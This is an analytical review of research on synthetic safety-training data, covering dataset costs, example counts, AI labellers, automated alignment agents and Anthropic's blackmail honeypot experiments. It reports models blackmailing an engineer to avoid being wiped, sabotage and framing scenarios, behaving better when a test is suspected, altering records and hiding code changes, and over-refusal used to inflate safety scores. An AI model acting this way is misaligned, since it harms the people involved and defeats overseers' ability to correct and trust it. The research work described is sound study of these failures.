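The paper's main measure is an F1 score, a kind of average of safety and willingness to answer harmless prompts. The model trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, and the one trained on human rankings scored 91.7. The human-rankings model was safer but scored lower because it refused too many harmless prompts, so a developer who cared far more about unsafe answers than about needless refusals could reasonably choose it. The human-review set was also small, with 70 prompts that called for a firm refusal and 283 that should have been answered.

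There is stronger evidence that rule-based rewards are easy to update. Adding them to a reward model trained on outdated safety data improved safety and reduced over-refusal by 10%, without anyone relabeling the old data. A change that only reorders existing propositions, such as ranking a judgmental refusal lower, needs new weights and another round of reinforcement learning.

The researchers labelled 518 synthetic answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions. A new proposition about something those answers do not cover would need new labels to check it. The grader also has to be capable. The largest grader averaged 93.6% accuracy on the propositions, while the smallest averaged 43.8%, below the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

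## What synthetic data saves in examples, computing and labour

A few hundred to a few thousand synthetic examples can sharply lower a model's unsafe output rate. This doesn't show that synthetic data makes safety training faster, because most studies compare a small synthetic dataset with no safety data, or with a larger dataset that differs in several other ways.

### The cost of a finished dataset

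A developer can estimate the total cost, including the drafts that get thrown away, as

C = (N ÷ a) × (g + j) + N × h + T.

The developer keeps N examples, and a is the acceptance rate, the share of drafts that survive filtering, so the number of drafts is N ÷ a. Each draft costs g to generate and j to judge, human review costs h per kept example, and training costs T.

If a developer wants 1,000 examples and accepts 25% of drafts, the generating model must write 4,000 drafts. At 500 tokens each, the drafts total 2 million tokens, and the judge then reads all of them. The trained model makes three passes over the kept examples and processes 1.5 million tokens, which is fewer than generation alone.

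Human review can account for most of the cost of synthetic data. Suppose writing and judging a draft costs 1 cent, human review costs $1 per kept example and training costs $20. The total is then $1,060, of which $1,000 pays for human review. Doubling the acceptance rate would save $20, and faster convergence would reduce only the $20 for training. Checking a random tenth of the examples instead of all of them would save $900, so at these prices synthetic data is cheap mainly when people don't read most of it.

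Real acceptance rates can be much lower than 25%. *STAR-1* collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and kept 40,961 after removing near-duplicates. DeepSeek-R1 answered each one, and GPT-4o scored the answers on safety, use of the right policy and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 answers got full marks on all three. *STAR-1* then cut these to 1,000 while balancing harm categories and sources, so it generated about 41 answers for every example it kept.

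DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token. A rule of thumb is that each parameter takes two operations per token in generation and six in training. Generating 41 drafts for each one kept therefore took about 3 trillion operations per kept token, if rejected drafts were as long as accepted ones. Training an 8-billion-parameter model for five passes took 240 billion operations per token, about a thirteenth as much. When many developers use the same dataset, the average computing per developer falls because only the first one has to generate it.

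### How many examples are enough

The best-known early result comes from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5-turbo rephrased the questions as instructions and wrote safe responses, mostly refusals, which the researchers reviewed by hand. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B. The figures below are for LLaMA 7B.

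| Safety examples added | Share of the mix | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 44 of 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe |
| 100 | 0.5% | Harmfulness scores began to fall |
| 500 to 1,000 | 2.4% to 4.8% | Harmfulness fell substantially |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | The model wrongly refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts |

Scores on three general tests changed by less than half a point between the first row and the last, so the main drawback of the extra examples was that the model became less willing to answer harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the safety data contained too few such prompts.

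The phrasing of the examples mattered as well as their number. Models trained on questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with malicious instructions more often than models trained on the same requests phrased as instructions. Any estimate of how many examples are enough therefore applies only to test prompts that resemble the training prompts, and the researchers did not test jailbreaks. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) proposes selecting examples by whether the answer is a refusal and by how widely they cover harm categories, instead of at random.

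*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* shows that safety fine-tuning needs little data. It doesn't show that model-written data works faster than human-written data, because none of its models were trained on human-written answers to the same 2,000 questions.

*SAGE-RT* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that expands a list of harms into many specific topics and formats. It produced 51,000 pairs of prompts and responses on more than 1,500 topics. A follow-up study, *Efficacy of the SAGE-RT Dataset for Model Safety Alignment*, reports that training on this data made models safer than training on two established human-labelled preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, with "only a fraction of the data".

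A fair test would use the same base model, training method and number of training steps. The abstract doesn't state whether the study did this, or how many examples each model received. Even the entire SAGE-RT dataset would count as "a fraction", since it is less than a third the size of *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2025), which contains 166,800 preference items.

The two rival datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, are also not a clean test of human data. The PKU-SafeRLHF paper describes joint annotation by humans and AI, so the dataset's labels are partly synthetic. Anthropic warns, in a passage quoted by Bianchi and colleagues, that training dialogue agents on HH-RLHF is likely to produce harmful models. Many of the preferred answers in HH-RLHF dodge a harmful request without refusing it. In one example, a user asks about the best time of day to rob a shop, and the assistant replies that it isn't familiar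 with stealing.

The SAGE-RT researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety products. In *Novel Testing Approach Improves LLM Safety and Robustness* (2024), the company reports a "near 100% reduction in unsafe outputs" for Mistral-7B-Instruct. SAGE-RT may well be a good dataset, but this result compares the model only with itself before safety training, so it can't show that SAGE-RT is more data-efficient than other datasets. The company also reports that general ability held up, but it gives no over-refusal rate.

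### Reasoning models

*STAR-1* trained five reasoning models on its 1,000 safety examples, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote. The models had originally learned to reason from R1's outputs as well. The unsafe output rates below are averages over four test sets, where Llama Guard judged one answer per prompt. The reasoning scores are averages over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge.

| Model | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
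|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 64.2% | 9.7% | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6% | 6.7% | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 5.4% | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.5% | 4.4% | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 31.6% | 3.9% | 74.8 | 76.1 |

The average unsafe rate fell from 46% to 6%. Training the 8B model took 45 minutes on eight GPUs.

The average reasoning score fell by 1.1 points, but much of the drop may be noise. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points. On the largest test, with about 12,000 questions, the smallest model lost 1.3 points and the other four gained slightly. These models seem to have lost little general knowledge, but the smaller tests can't rule out modest losses in mathematics or coding.

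*STAR-1* also compares its data with SafeChain, an earlier safety dataset of 40,000 reasoned answers. Training the 7B model on 1,000 SafeChain examples left an unsafe rate of 32.9%, and training it on all 40,000 left 29.4%. With 1,000 *STAR-1* examples, the rate was 16.1% when the examples had middling judge scores and 6.7% when they had top scores. Filtering therefore reduced unsafe output far more than adding examples did. But the stricter filter required 41 drafts for each example kept, so the extra generation offset some of the saving in training.

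The reasoning text in the examples helped models that reason before they answer. Without it, the unsafe rate after training rose from 6.7% to 20.8% for the 7B model and from 9.7% to 45.9% for the smallest model. Ordinary chat models had lower unsafe rates when trained on the answers alone, which also saves tokens. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct ended with an unsafe rate of 2.3% after this training, compared with 8.6% after training on the full examples.

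Over-refusal reappeared in two models trained on *STAR-1*, averaging 31.1%. The researchers had GPT-4o turn harmful requests into similar harmless ones, had DeepSeek-R1 answer them, and kept 915 examples. Adding these lowered over-refusal to 21.9% but raised the unsafe rate from 6.0% to 9.7%. Because the additions nearly doubled the dataset and reversed part of the safety gain, a developer who needs both rates to be low should plan for more than 1,000 examples.

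### The price and quality of preference labels

Preference labels allow a more direct comparison, because a person and a model can label the same pair of answers. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) made this comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one reward model on human labels from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, then used each to train the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small with reinforcement learning. Human reviewers judged 36% of answers harmful before reinforcement learning, 24% after training with human labels and 12% after training with model labels. Reviewers had no significant preference between the two trained models on helpfulness.

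This is the strongest evidence in this section that synthetic labels can replace human ones, since both sets of labels covered the same pairs of answers and people did the final grading. However, Anthropic's crowdworkers had made the human labels for an earlier project, under different instructions from those the researchers gave PaLM 2. Better instructions for the crowdworkers might have closed some of the gap.

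Lee and colleagues estimated that a label costs about $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a human, or about 11 times as much. They left out several costs, including training the annotators, having several people label each pair, and setting up the model labeller. The gap has since widened. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives 2026 prices of $1 to more than $10 for a human preference and less than $0.01 for a model's, which makes the human preference at least 100 times as expensive.

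AI labels are cheap enough that researchers can spend more on each one. PaLM 2's judgements tended to depend on the order of the answers, so Lee and colleagues asked for each judgement twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the results. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports a larger gain from more careful labelling. Using GPT-3.5-turbo to label nine answers to a prompt cost ¥0.32, compared with about ¥150 for human annotators, but its labels on mathematics problems were right only 56% of the time. A procedure with several steps cost ¥0.03 more per prompt and raised accuracy to 80%.

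Buying more labels from a model judge doesn't reduce its bias, and neither does adding test prompts. Suppose 60% of people prefer a refusal with an explanation to a blunt one, and a model judge overstates that preference by 5 percentage points. A thousand human labels would estimate the rate with a standard error of about 1.5 points. For the same money, a developer could buy 100,000 model labels, but their estimate would be very close to 65%, so the human estimate would usually be more accurate.

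A statistical review, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes methods that combine many biased model labels with a few good human ones. In principle, the human labels can correct the bias while the model labels supply the volume. Lee and colleagues tried a simple combination of the two and found no improvement over human labels alone. The textbook concludes that cheaper alternatives have not completely replaced human data.

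### Calendar time

Developers may spend months designing a dataset. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study by Anthropic fellows and staff, tested whether AI agents could shorten that time. It gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of misbehaviour to fix in small open-weight models. The last column gives the median number of training examples in the methods the agents proposed.

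| Failure | Behaviour to fix | Median examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text about them | 300 |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | 350 |
| Deception | Stating something the model represents as false | 430–470 |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 430–470 |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for advantage | 430–470 |
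| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 900 |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for what the user wants | 1,000 |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 1,490 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 2,010 |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | 2,800 |

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and results, proposed a method and wrote it up, then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks whose test items the agents never saw. The agents could not use training data from Claude or any other model larger than the target. About three quarters of the 1,601 proposed methods used the target model's own outputs as training data.

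The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that training closed:

(score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before).

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. If the score is the share of safe answers, the unsafe rate falls by 75%, from 40% to 10%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

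The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, they also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never worked on, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The variety of benchmarks mattered. When agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on one of two related benchmarks, and it worsened results on the other.

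The researchers also collected 30 proposals from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's headline figures for deception are that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but these figures compare the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. The agents' advantage over the best human proposal was 20%. The people also couldn't test and revise their ideas, and Chen and colleagues decline to treat the result as a direct contest.

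Automated agents and human researchers differ less in total cost than in hourly rate. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960 before GPU time, and eight hours of a researcher's time would cost $1,200. For similar sums, a developer could get about 150 tested proposals from the agents or one untested proposal from the researcher. Most of the saving in calendar time comes from fast automatic scoring, which human researchers could use too.

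The agents' methods lowered scores on a test of following precise instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods still passed the check on general ability because it could reliably detect only drops of roughly 11 to 13 points. Over-refusal was again the easiest way to get a high safety score. In a separate run on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, methods that failed an over-refusal check closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that passed.

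For seven of the ten failures, dataset size had almost no correlation with the agents' scores. In a test on sycophancy, agents limited to ordinary supervised fine-tuning closed at most 4.5% of the gap when they could construct their own data and 6% when they could use only public data. Allowing a training objective that keeps the model close to a chosen teacher's predictions raised the figure to 18.7%, and removing the restrictions raised it to 26.4%. Each condition had only one run, so the first two figures are effectively tied. Still, freedom to generate data did not help much without a better way of learning from it. The 28-fold token saving that Kutasov and colleagues report likewise came from changing what the examples taught.

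Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. It tested more than 50 datasets with Petri, a tool in which one model probes another for bad behaviour over a long conversation. The best dataset had about 2,400 examples, drawn from simple templates and public data. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

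That ratio probably overstates the saving. The early version had already trained on some alignment data, and production training presumably teaches much more than these ten behaviours. Sonnet 5 also picked the winner using the same audit that produced the 65%, so a lucky result was more likely to be chosen. Because the examples came from templates and public datasets, the experiment is better evidence for careful selection than for model-written text.

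Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains in their study survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this limit is serious because much alignment research consists of tasks that are hard to check. On such tasks, agents could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments without intending to deceive. Fast automated work is most useful where people already know how to measure the failure, and rare or new failures may still take as long to find as before.

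## Training on explained choices instead of correct actions alone

Blackmail was one such new failure. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of its Claude 4 models, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs of a staged scenario. Kutasov and colleagues wrote thousands of similar scenarios, kept the transcripts in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This lowered the misalignment rate surprisingly little. The rate fell much further when they improved the explanations in the examples of why the choice was right.

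### The three honeypots

The researchers measured progress with their three honeypot evaluations. In the blackmail scenario, the model handles a company's email and has instructions to serve American interests. It reads emails showing that the company is about to wipe it and that Kyle, the employee in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. The other two scenarios involve sabotaging cancer research and framing someone for crimes.

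In one transcript of the blackmail scenario, a model called the plan an "ethical gray area" and went ahead because decommissioning would end its ability to serve American interests. After training on the best dataset, the model listed five options. It rejected blackmail. It also rejected telling the leadership about the affair, which it called a misuse of private information. It let the wipe proceed because the company had made a legitimate decision.

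Sonnet 4's misalignment rate started at 22%, averaged over the three scenarios. That average could come from 22% in each scenario, or from 66% in one and 0% in the other two, so a fall in the average doesn't show that all three kinds of misconduct became rarer.

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the 2025 study behind the blackmail scenario, found that Claude misbehaved less when it said it was being tested and more when it said the situation was real. A lower rate of misbehaviour after training could mean the model behaves better or suspects a test more often. The models in the new experiments had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenario, so they can't have read about it. They could still have learned to recognise this kind of scenario, especially from thousands of staged dilemmas.

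Before trying to fix the behaviour, the researchers tested whether their own training had caused it. They ran a scaled-down version of Anthropic's later training stages, focused on safety data, on a smaller model. The misalignment rate fell slightly and soon levelled off. They concluded that the behaviour came from pretraining and that chat-based safety training had failed to remove it. In their view, the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it with the kind of plot found in science fiction. The run makes it unlikely that safety training was rewarding blackmail, but it is weaker evidence about training for other skills, such as reinforcement learning on coding tasks, because it focused on safety data.

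### Training on the right action

The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots. In one, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats is about to compete with another system, and staff emails suggest sabotaging the rival. The researchers sampled answers from the model and used a language model to discard those in which the assistant did what the scenario tempted it to do. They then fine-tuned on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens.

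Although every transcript showed the right action in a situation much like the test, training on them reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well. The researchers suspect that this preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such a setting.

The result was probably weak partly because the model was training on its own unedited answers. If Sonnet 4 also took the bait in 22% of the training scenarios, the other 78% of its answers would have passed the filter unchanged. A student that matched the filtered data perfectly would never take the bait, but each acceptable answer would be only 1.28 times as likely as before (1 ÷ 0.78). That small change is spread over transcripts that average 3,000 tokens, most of which the model would have written anyway.

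The transcripts also contained little discussion of ethics. In the fishing-boat example, the model mostly weighs vessel safety against repair delays. It rejects sabotage in one sentence, citing its integrity and the risk of unpredictable consequences.

### Adding an ethical instruction

The researchers next added an ethical instruction to the system prompt while Claude wrote its answers, and removed it before training. This is a form of context distillation. They tried seven instructions, on themes such as honesty, deference to human decisions and open objection to unjust rules. The best instruction combined several themes, and training on the answers Claude wrote with it reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%.

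The answers written under the combined instruction discuss ethics at greater length. In one example, the model considers altering performance data to survive an unfair comparison with another system. It notes that this would be falsification and that it has a duty to be transparent. It decides to finish its urgent work, document the problem, and object to the comparison through proper channels.

The researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset, so dataset size doesn't explain the improvement. Making the dataset about three times larger lowered the rate further, to about 1%.

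| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Training tokens | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots with filtered answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots with answers written under the best instruction | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers also tested the opposite instruction, which told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, by placing it before well-behaved answers during training. This instruction normally makes misconduct more likely, so the model has to learn to behave well under stronger pressure. They report that this lowered the misalignment rate more.

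Kutasov and colleagues conclude that "the reasons matter more than the actions". Their experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, because the ethical instruction changed the model's actions as well as its reasons. For example, the model openly objected to an unfair comparison and used proper channels. A cleaner test would train a second model on the same successful transcripts with the explanations deleted and the decisions unchanged.

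"Reasons" here also means the explanation in the model's visible answer. For all of these datasets, the researchers turned off extended thinking, the private reasoning that some models produce before they answer.

### Advice on someone else's dilemma

Training on near-copies of a test makes the test less informative, so the researchers looked for data that would improve the score without resembling the test's scenarios. The best dataset they found, which they call "difficult advice", consists of ordinary conversations in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks the AI what to do. The AI has no tools and nothing at stake.

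In an example the researchers chose at random, the user is a security architect for a power grid. Staff must approve any automated defence that could affect more than 10% of the network, a rule introduced after an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers. Attackers now exploit the delay, and the architect wants to know how far to raise the threshold. Claude declines to name a number. It suggests automating small, reversible measures and requiring human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service.

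The pipeline for producing these conversations has six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. Have Claude Sonnet 4 draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and rewrite it.
5. Generate an answer under a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
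6. Have a new instance of Claude read the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit it better.

The prompt review removes signs of artificial writing. The researchers warn about users who introduce themselves by name, messages that are too long and tidy, and system prompts that describe tools clearly unavailable to the model. The final misalignment rate was about 1% with the review and 2% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

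Leaving out the last step, rewriting the answers, raised the rate to 19%, which is barely better than with no training. Kutasov and colleagues describe the difference as a 19-fold reduction from a single step. That ratio is very sensitive to the final rate, since a rate of 2% instead of 1% would halve it. The drop of about 18 percentage points is a more reliable measure, and it leaves little doubt that the rewriting mattered.

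The rewriting result also shows that including an explanation is not enough to lower the misalignment rate much. The unrewritten answers came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, and advice about a dilemma nearly always includes reasons, yet training on those answers hardly changed the rate. The explanation may have to be a good one, or it may only have to differ from what Sonnet 4 would have written by default. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because the rewriting changed both the quality of the explanations and their similarity to Sonnet 4's default writing.

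The advice dataset is also closer to the test than it looks. At the start of the pipeline, the researchers gave the model a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked it for relevant principles from the constitution. The temporary instruction for writing answers included a part of the constitution about being safe. The conversations look nothing like the honeypots, but many of them probably teach the same lesson about respecting human oversight, as the power-grid example does.

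It is still impressive that training on advice to users changed what the model did when its own survival was at stake. But the researchers could target the dataset so well only because they already knew about the failure, so the result doesn't show that a few million tokens of general ethical advice would prevent failures that nobody has noticed yet.

### What the 28-fold figure counts

The 28-fold reduction in training tokens comes from comparing two datasets that both lowered the misalignment rate to about 1%. Many claims about efficient data don't compare datasets that achieve the same result.

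The ratio of 28 depends on which dataset sizes the researchers tried. Honeypot data gave about 3% at 29 million tokens and about 1% at 85 million, so it may have reached 1% somewhere in between, and the ratio could be as low as about 10. It could also be higher than 28 if fewer than 3 million tokens of advice would have been enough.

The reduction is smaller when measured in conversations instead of tokens. At 3,000 tokens per transcript, the 85 million tokens of honeypot data amount to about 28,000 transcripts. The power-grid conversation is roughly 1,100 tokens long. If that length is typical, the advice dataset has about 2,700 conversations, about a tenth as many.

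The uncounted work of generating, reviewing and rewriting the data could take more compute than training on it. This rough estimate assumes that all the models are the same size and uses the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each token that a model reads or writes. If the honeypot pipeline writes each kept token once and a judge reads it once, the total is 10 operations per parameter for each kept token, including training. The advice pipeline handles more text because it writes several drafts and rereads parts of the constitution. If it handles 10 tokens for each one it keeps, the total is 26, of which 6 are for training.

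| | Honeypots | Difficult advice |
|---|---|---|
| Kept tokens | 85 million | 3 million |
| Operations per parameter for each kept token | 10 | 26 |
| Total operations per parameter | 850 million | 78 million |

On these assumptions, the advice dataset reduces computing by a factor of about 11 rather than 28. If the pipeline had to process 100 tokens for each one it kept, the factor would fall to about 1.4. The true figure depends mostly on how much of the constitution the model rereads for each conversation.

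Neither total includes the failed variants, which a developer using the finished recipe would not need to repeat. The advice dataset also improved behaviour outside the honeypots, which is a more important advantage than its small size.

### Better test scores without better audits

Kutasov and colleagues checked their models with an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader set of failures than the three honeypots. They report that training on scenarios very similar to the honeypots did not improve results on this assessment. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice scored best overall on misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of honeypot scenarios.

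A model can learn a narrow rule from honeypot data. Thousands of transcripts show a refusal to misbehave in scenarios with the same features, such as a threatened shutdown and a chance to undermine a rival. A model can fit those transcripts by learning to be careful whenever these features appear, without learning why sabotage is wrong. That rule may not help when the temptation takes another form.

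The test score can then be misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of tempting situations, whether or not they resemble the test, and 5% of tempting situations do resemble it. If training cuts the rate in the test-like situations to 1% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls by a factor of 20, but the overall rate falls only to about 19%.

Training of this kind can leave a developer worse informed. Before training, the 22% misalignment rate on the honeypots was a sign of a wider problem. Training removes that sign but may leave most of the problem in place. Kutasov and colleagues therefore call such training risky, except for narrow faults, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak, where the behaviour on the test is the whole problem.

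Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Only two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were trained on the synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only supporting evidence for the controlled experiment's result.

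Anthropic also says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's own score means little because the model was trained on similar scenarios. The scores of later models are more informative, though if a model was pretrained after Anthropic published the scenario, its training data may have included descriptions of it.

A drop in the unsafe output rate is more convincing when the tests differ from each other and from the training data. Chen and colleagues used automated researchers to optimise scores on several benchmarks at once, and also audited the trained models with Petri in conversations of up to five turns. Models trained with their best methods did better than the untrained models in almost every audit, and audit results improved as benchmark scores rose. Better benchmark scores can therefore accompany better behaviour elsewhere,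 at least in small models and for failures that researchers already know how to measure.

Even in a broad audit, researchers can test only for behaviours they thought to look for. After making progress in reducing blackmail, Anthropic explored other simulated workplaces and described agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript, none of which would have been revealed by even a perfect score on the blackmail test.

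### Unused tools in reinforcement learning

The researchers also tested whether more varied data would help in reinforcement learning. They did some initial fine-tuning on the base model used for Sonnet 4, then trained copies on different mixtures of safety exercises. Most of the standard exercises contain a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt, with a short system prompt or none.

For the varied exercises, the researchers kept the user's message and changed what surrounded it. They added definitions of tools the model could call, although none was useful for the task. They also wrote longer and more varied system prompts, some of which described circumstances that supposedly justified helping with the harmful request. A person was still talking to the model in every exercise, so none closely resembled the honeypots.

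Models that trained on a mix of standard and varied exercises improved more per training step on the honeypots. This may be because a model trained only on plain chats learns to be careful in plain chats, and treats a list of tools as a sign of a different kind of task. Adding unused tools to the safety exercises would weaken that association. It would also take little work, because the developer could reuse the existing harmful requests.

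The size of the benefit is less clear. *Teaching Claude Why* says in its introduction that training in these environments "substantially reduced" misalignment, but in its results section it calls the improvement in speed "small but significant". The more modest wording seems safer. Tool definitions and long system prompts also add text to each exercise, so a model that needs fewer steps may not need proportionally less computing. The researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so this experiment doesn't show whether the tools alone would help.

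### How far the training carries over

Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on small and mid-sized Claude models. Anthropic has applied their methods to every production model since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but it has no systematic evidence on how the methods work as models become more capable. Other developers may get different results with their own base models and training systems. The researchers also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in reinforcement learning environments that reward cheating. They say that Anthropic's audits can't rule out situations in which Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action on its own.

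Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. In 2025, Anthropic had seen no evidence of agentic misalignment in real deployments.

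Kutasov and colleagues showed that training can carry over to very different situations, which is compatible with Lindsey's statement that it often doesn't. Several of the datasets Kutasov's team tested gave disappointing results: the filtered honeypots, the transcripts chosen by the preference model, and the advice without rewritten answers. The team found the successful version after trying many variants and using a test to identify the ones that failed. A developer who wrote a plausible dataset and trained on it once should probably expect a result closer to Lindsey's description. Kutasov's team also tested constitutional documents and fictional stories, which teach reasons too, but at an earlier stage of training.

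Lindsey raises a further difficulty for training on explanations. Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The advice dataset trains a model on what to write, which should improve its choices as long as the written reasons guide them. If a model decides without relying on those reasons, training could improve the explanation and leave the choice unchanged. A honeypot test would still detect open misconduct such as a blackmail email, but reviewers could miss misconduct in less visible decisions if they rely on the model's own account.

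## Answers from the model itself compared with answers from other models

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice that improved its own behaviour. Many developers instead take safe answers from the strongest model available. This can backfire in preference pairs, because the trained model may learn to tell two models' writing apart instead of learning what makes an answer safe. The evidence is more mixed for supervised fine-tuning. Training a model on its own answers tends to damage its reasoning less, though those answers can also carry its family's unwanted traits. They improve safety much only if the developer first makes them better than the model's usual answers.

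### How DPO learns from a pair

Take a prompt x with a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. The loss that DPO minimises, averaged over all pairs, is

L = −log σ(m), where

m = β [ log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ].

π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a frozen copy from before training assigns to it. The first logarithm measures how far training has raised the probability of the chosen answer, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. Their difference, multiplied by a constant β, is the margin m. The function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) converts the margin into a number between 0 and 1.

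Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is scaled by the gradient weight σ(−m), which shrinks along with the loss as the margin m grows.

| Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Every pair starts at a margin of 0 because the model and its frozen copy start out identical. At a margin of 5, a pair has about 1/75 of its original influence on training. This is reasonable if the model has learned the intended behaviour by then. But the formula contains only probabilities, so any feature that separates chosen answers from rejected ones can raise the margin, including sentence length or a common opening phrase.

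Small changes of style are enough to produce a large margin. With β = 0.1, a margin of 5 requires the difference between the logarithms to reach 50. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the model could reach this by making every chosen token 28% more likely and every rejected token 22% less likely. If one model wrote all the chosen answers and another wrote all the rejected ones, a general shift toward the first writer's style could produce this margin on nearly every pair. The model would then stop learning from these pairs before it had learned much about harm.

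### Seven sources of preference pairs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) appear to have made this comparison in *More is Less*. They fine-tuned six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 safety examples. They then built seven sets of preference pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts and ran DPO on each set, with β = 0.1. They tested every model on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

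In the table of attack success rates below, "ranked" means that a reward model picked the best answer as chosen and the worst as rejected.

| Source of the pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer chosen, own answer rejected | 53% | 56% | 30% | 52% | 66% | 66% |
| Larger open model's answer chosen, own answer rejected | 47% | 50% | 33% | 62% | 69% | 68% |
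| Human-preferred answer chosen, own answer rejected | 51% | 64% | 31% | 56% | 69% | 68% |
| Answers from the six models, ranked | 39% | 26% | 3% | 17% | 45% | 40% |
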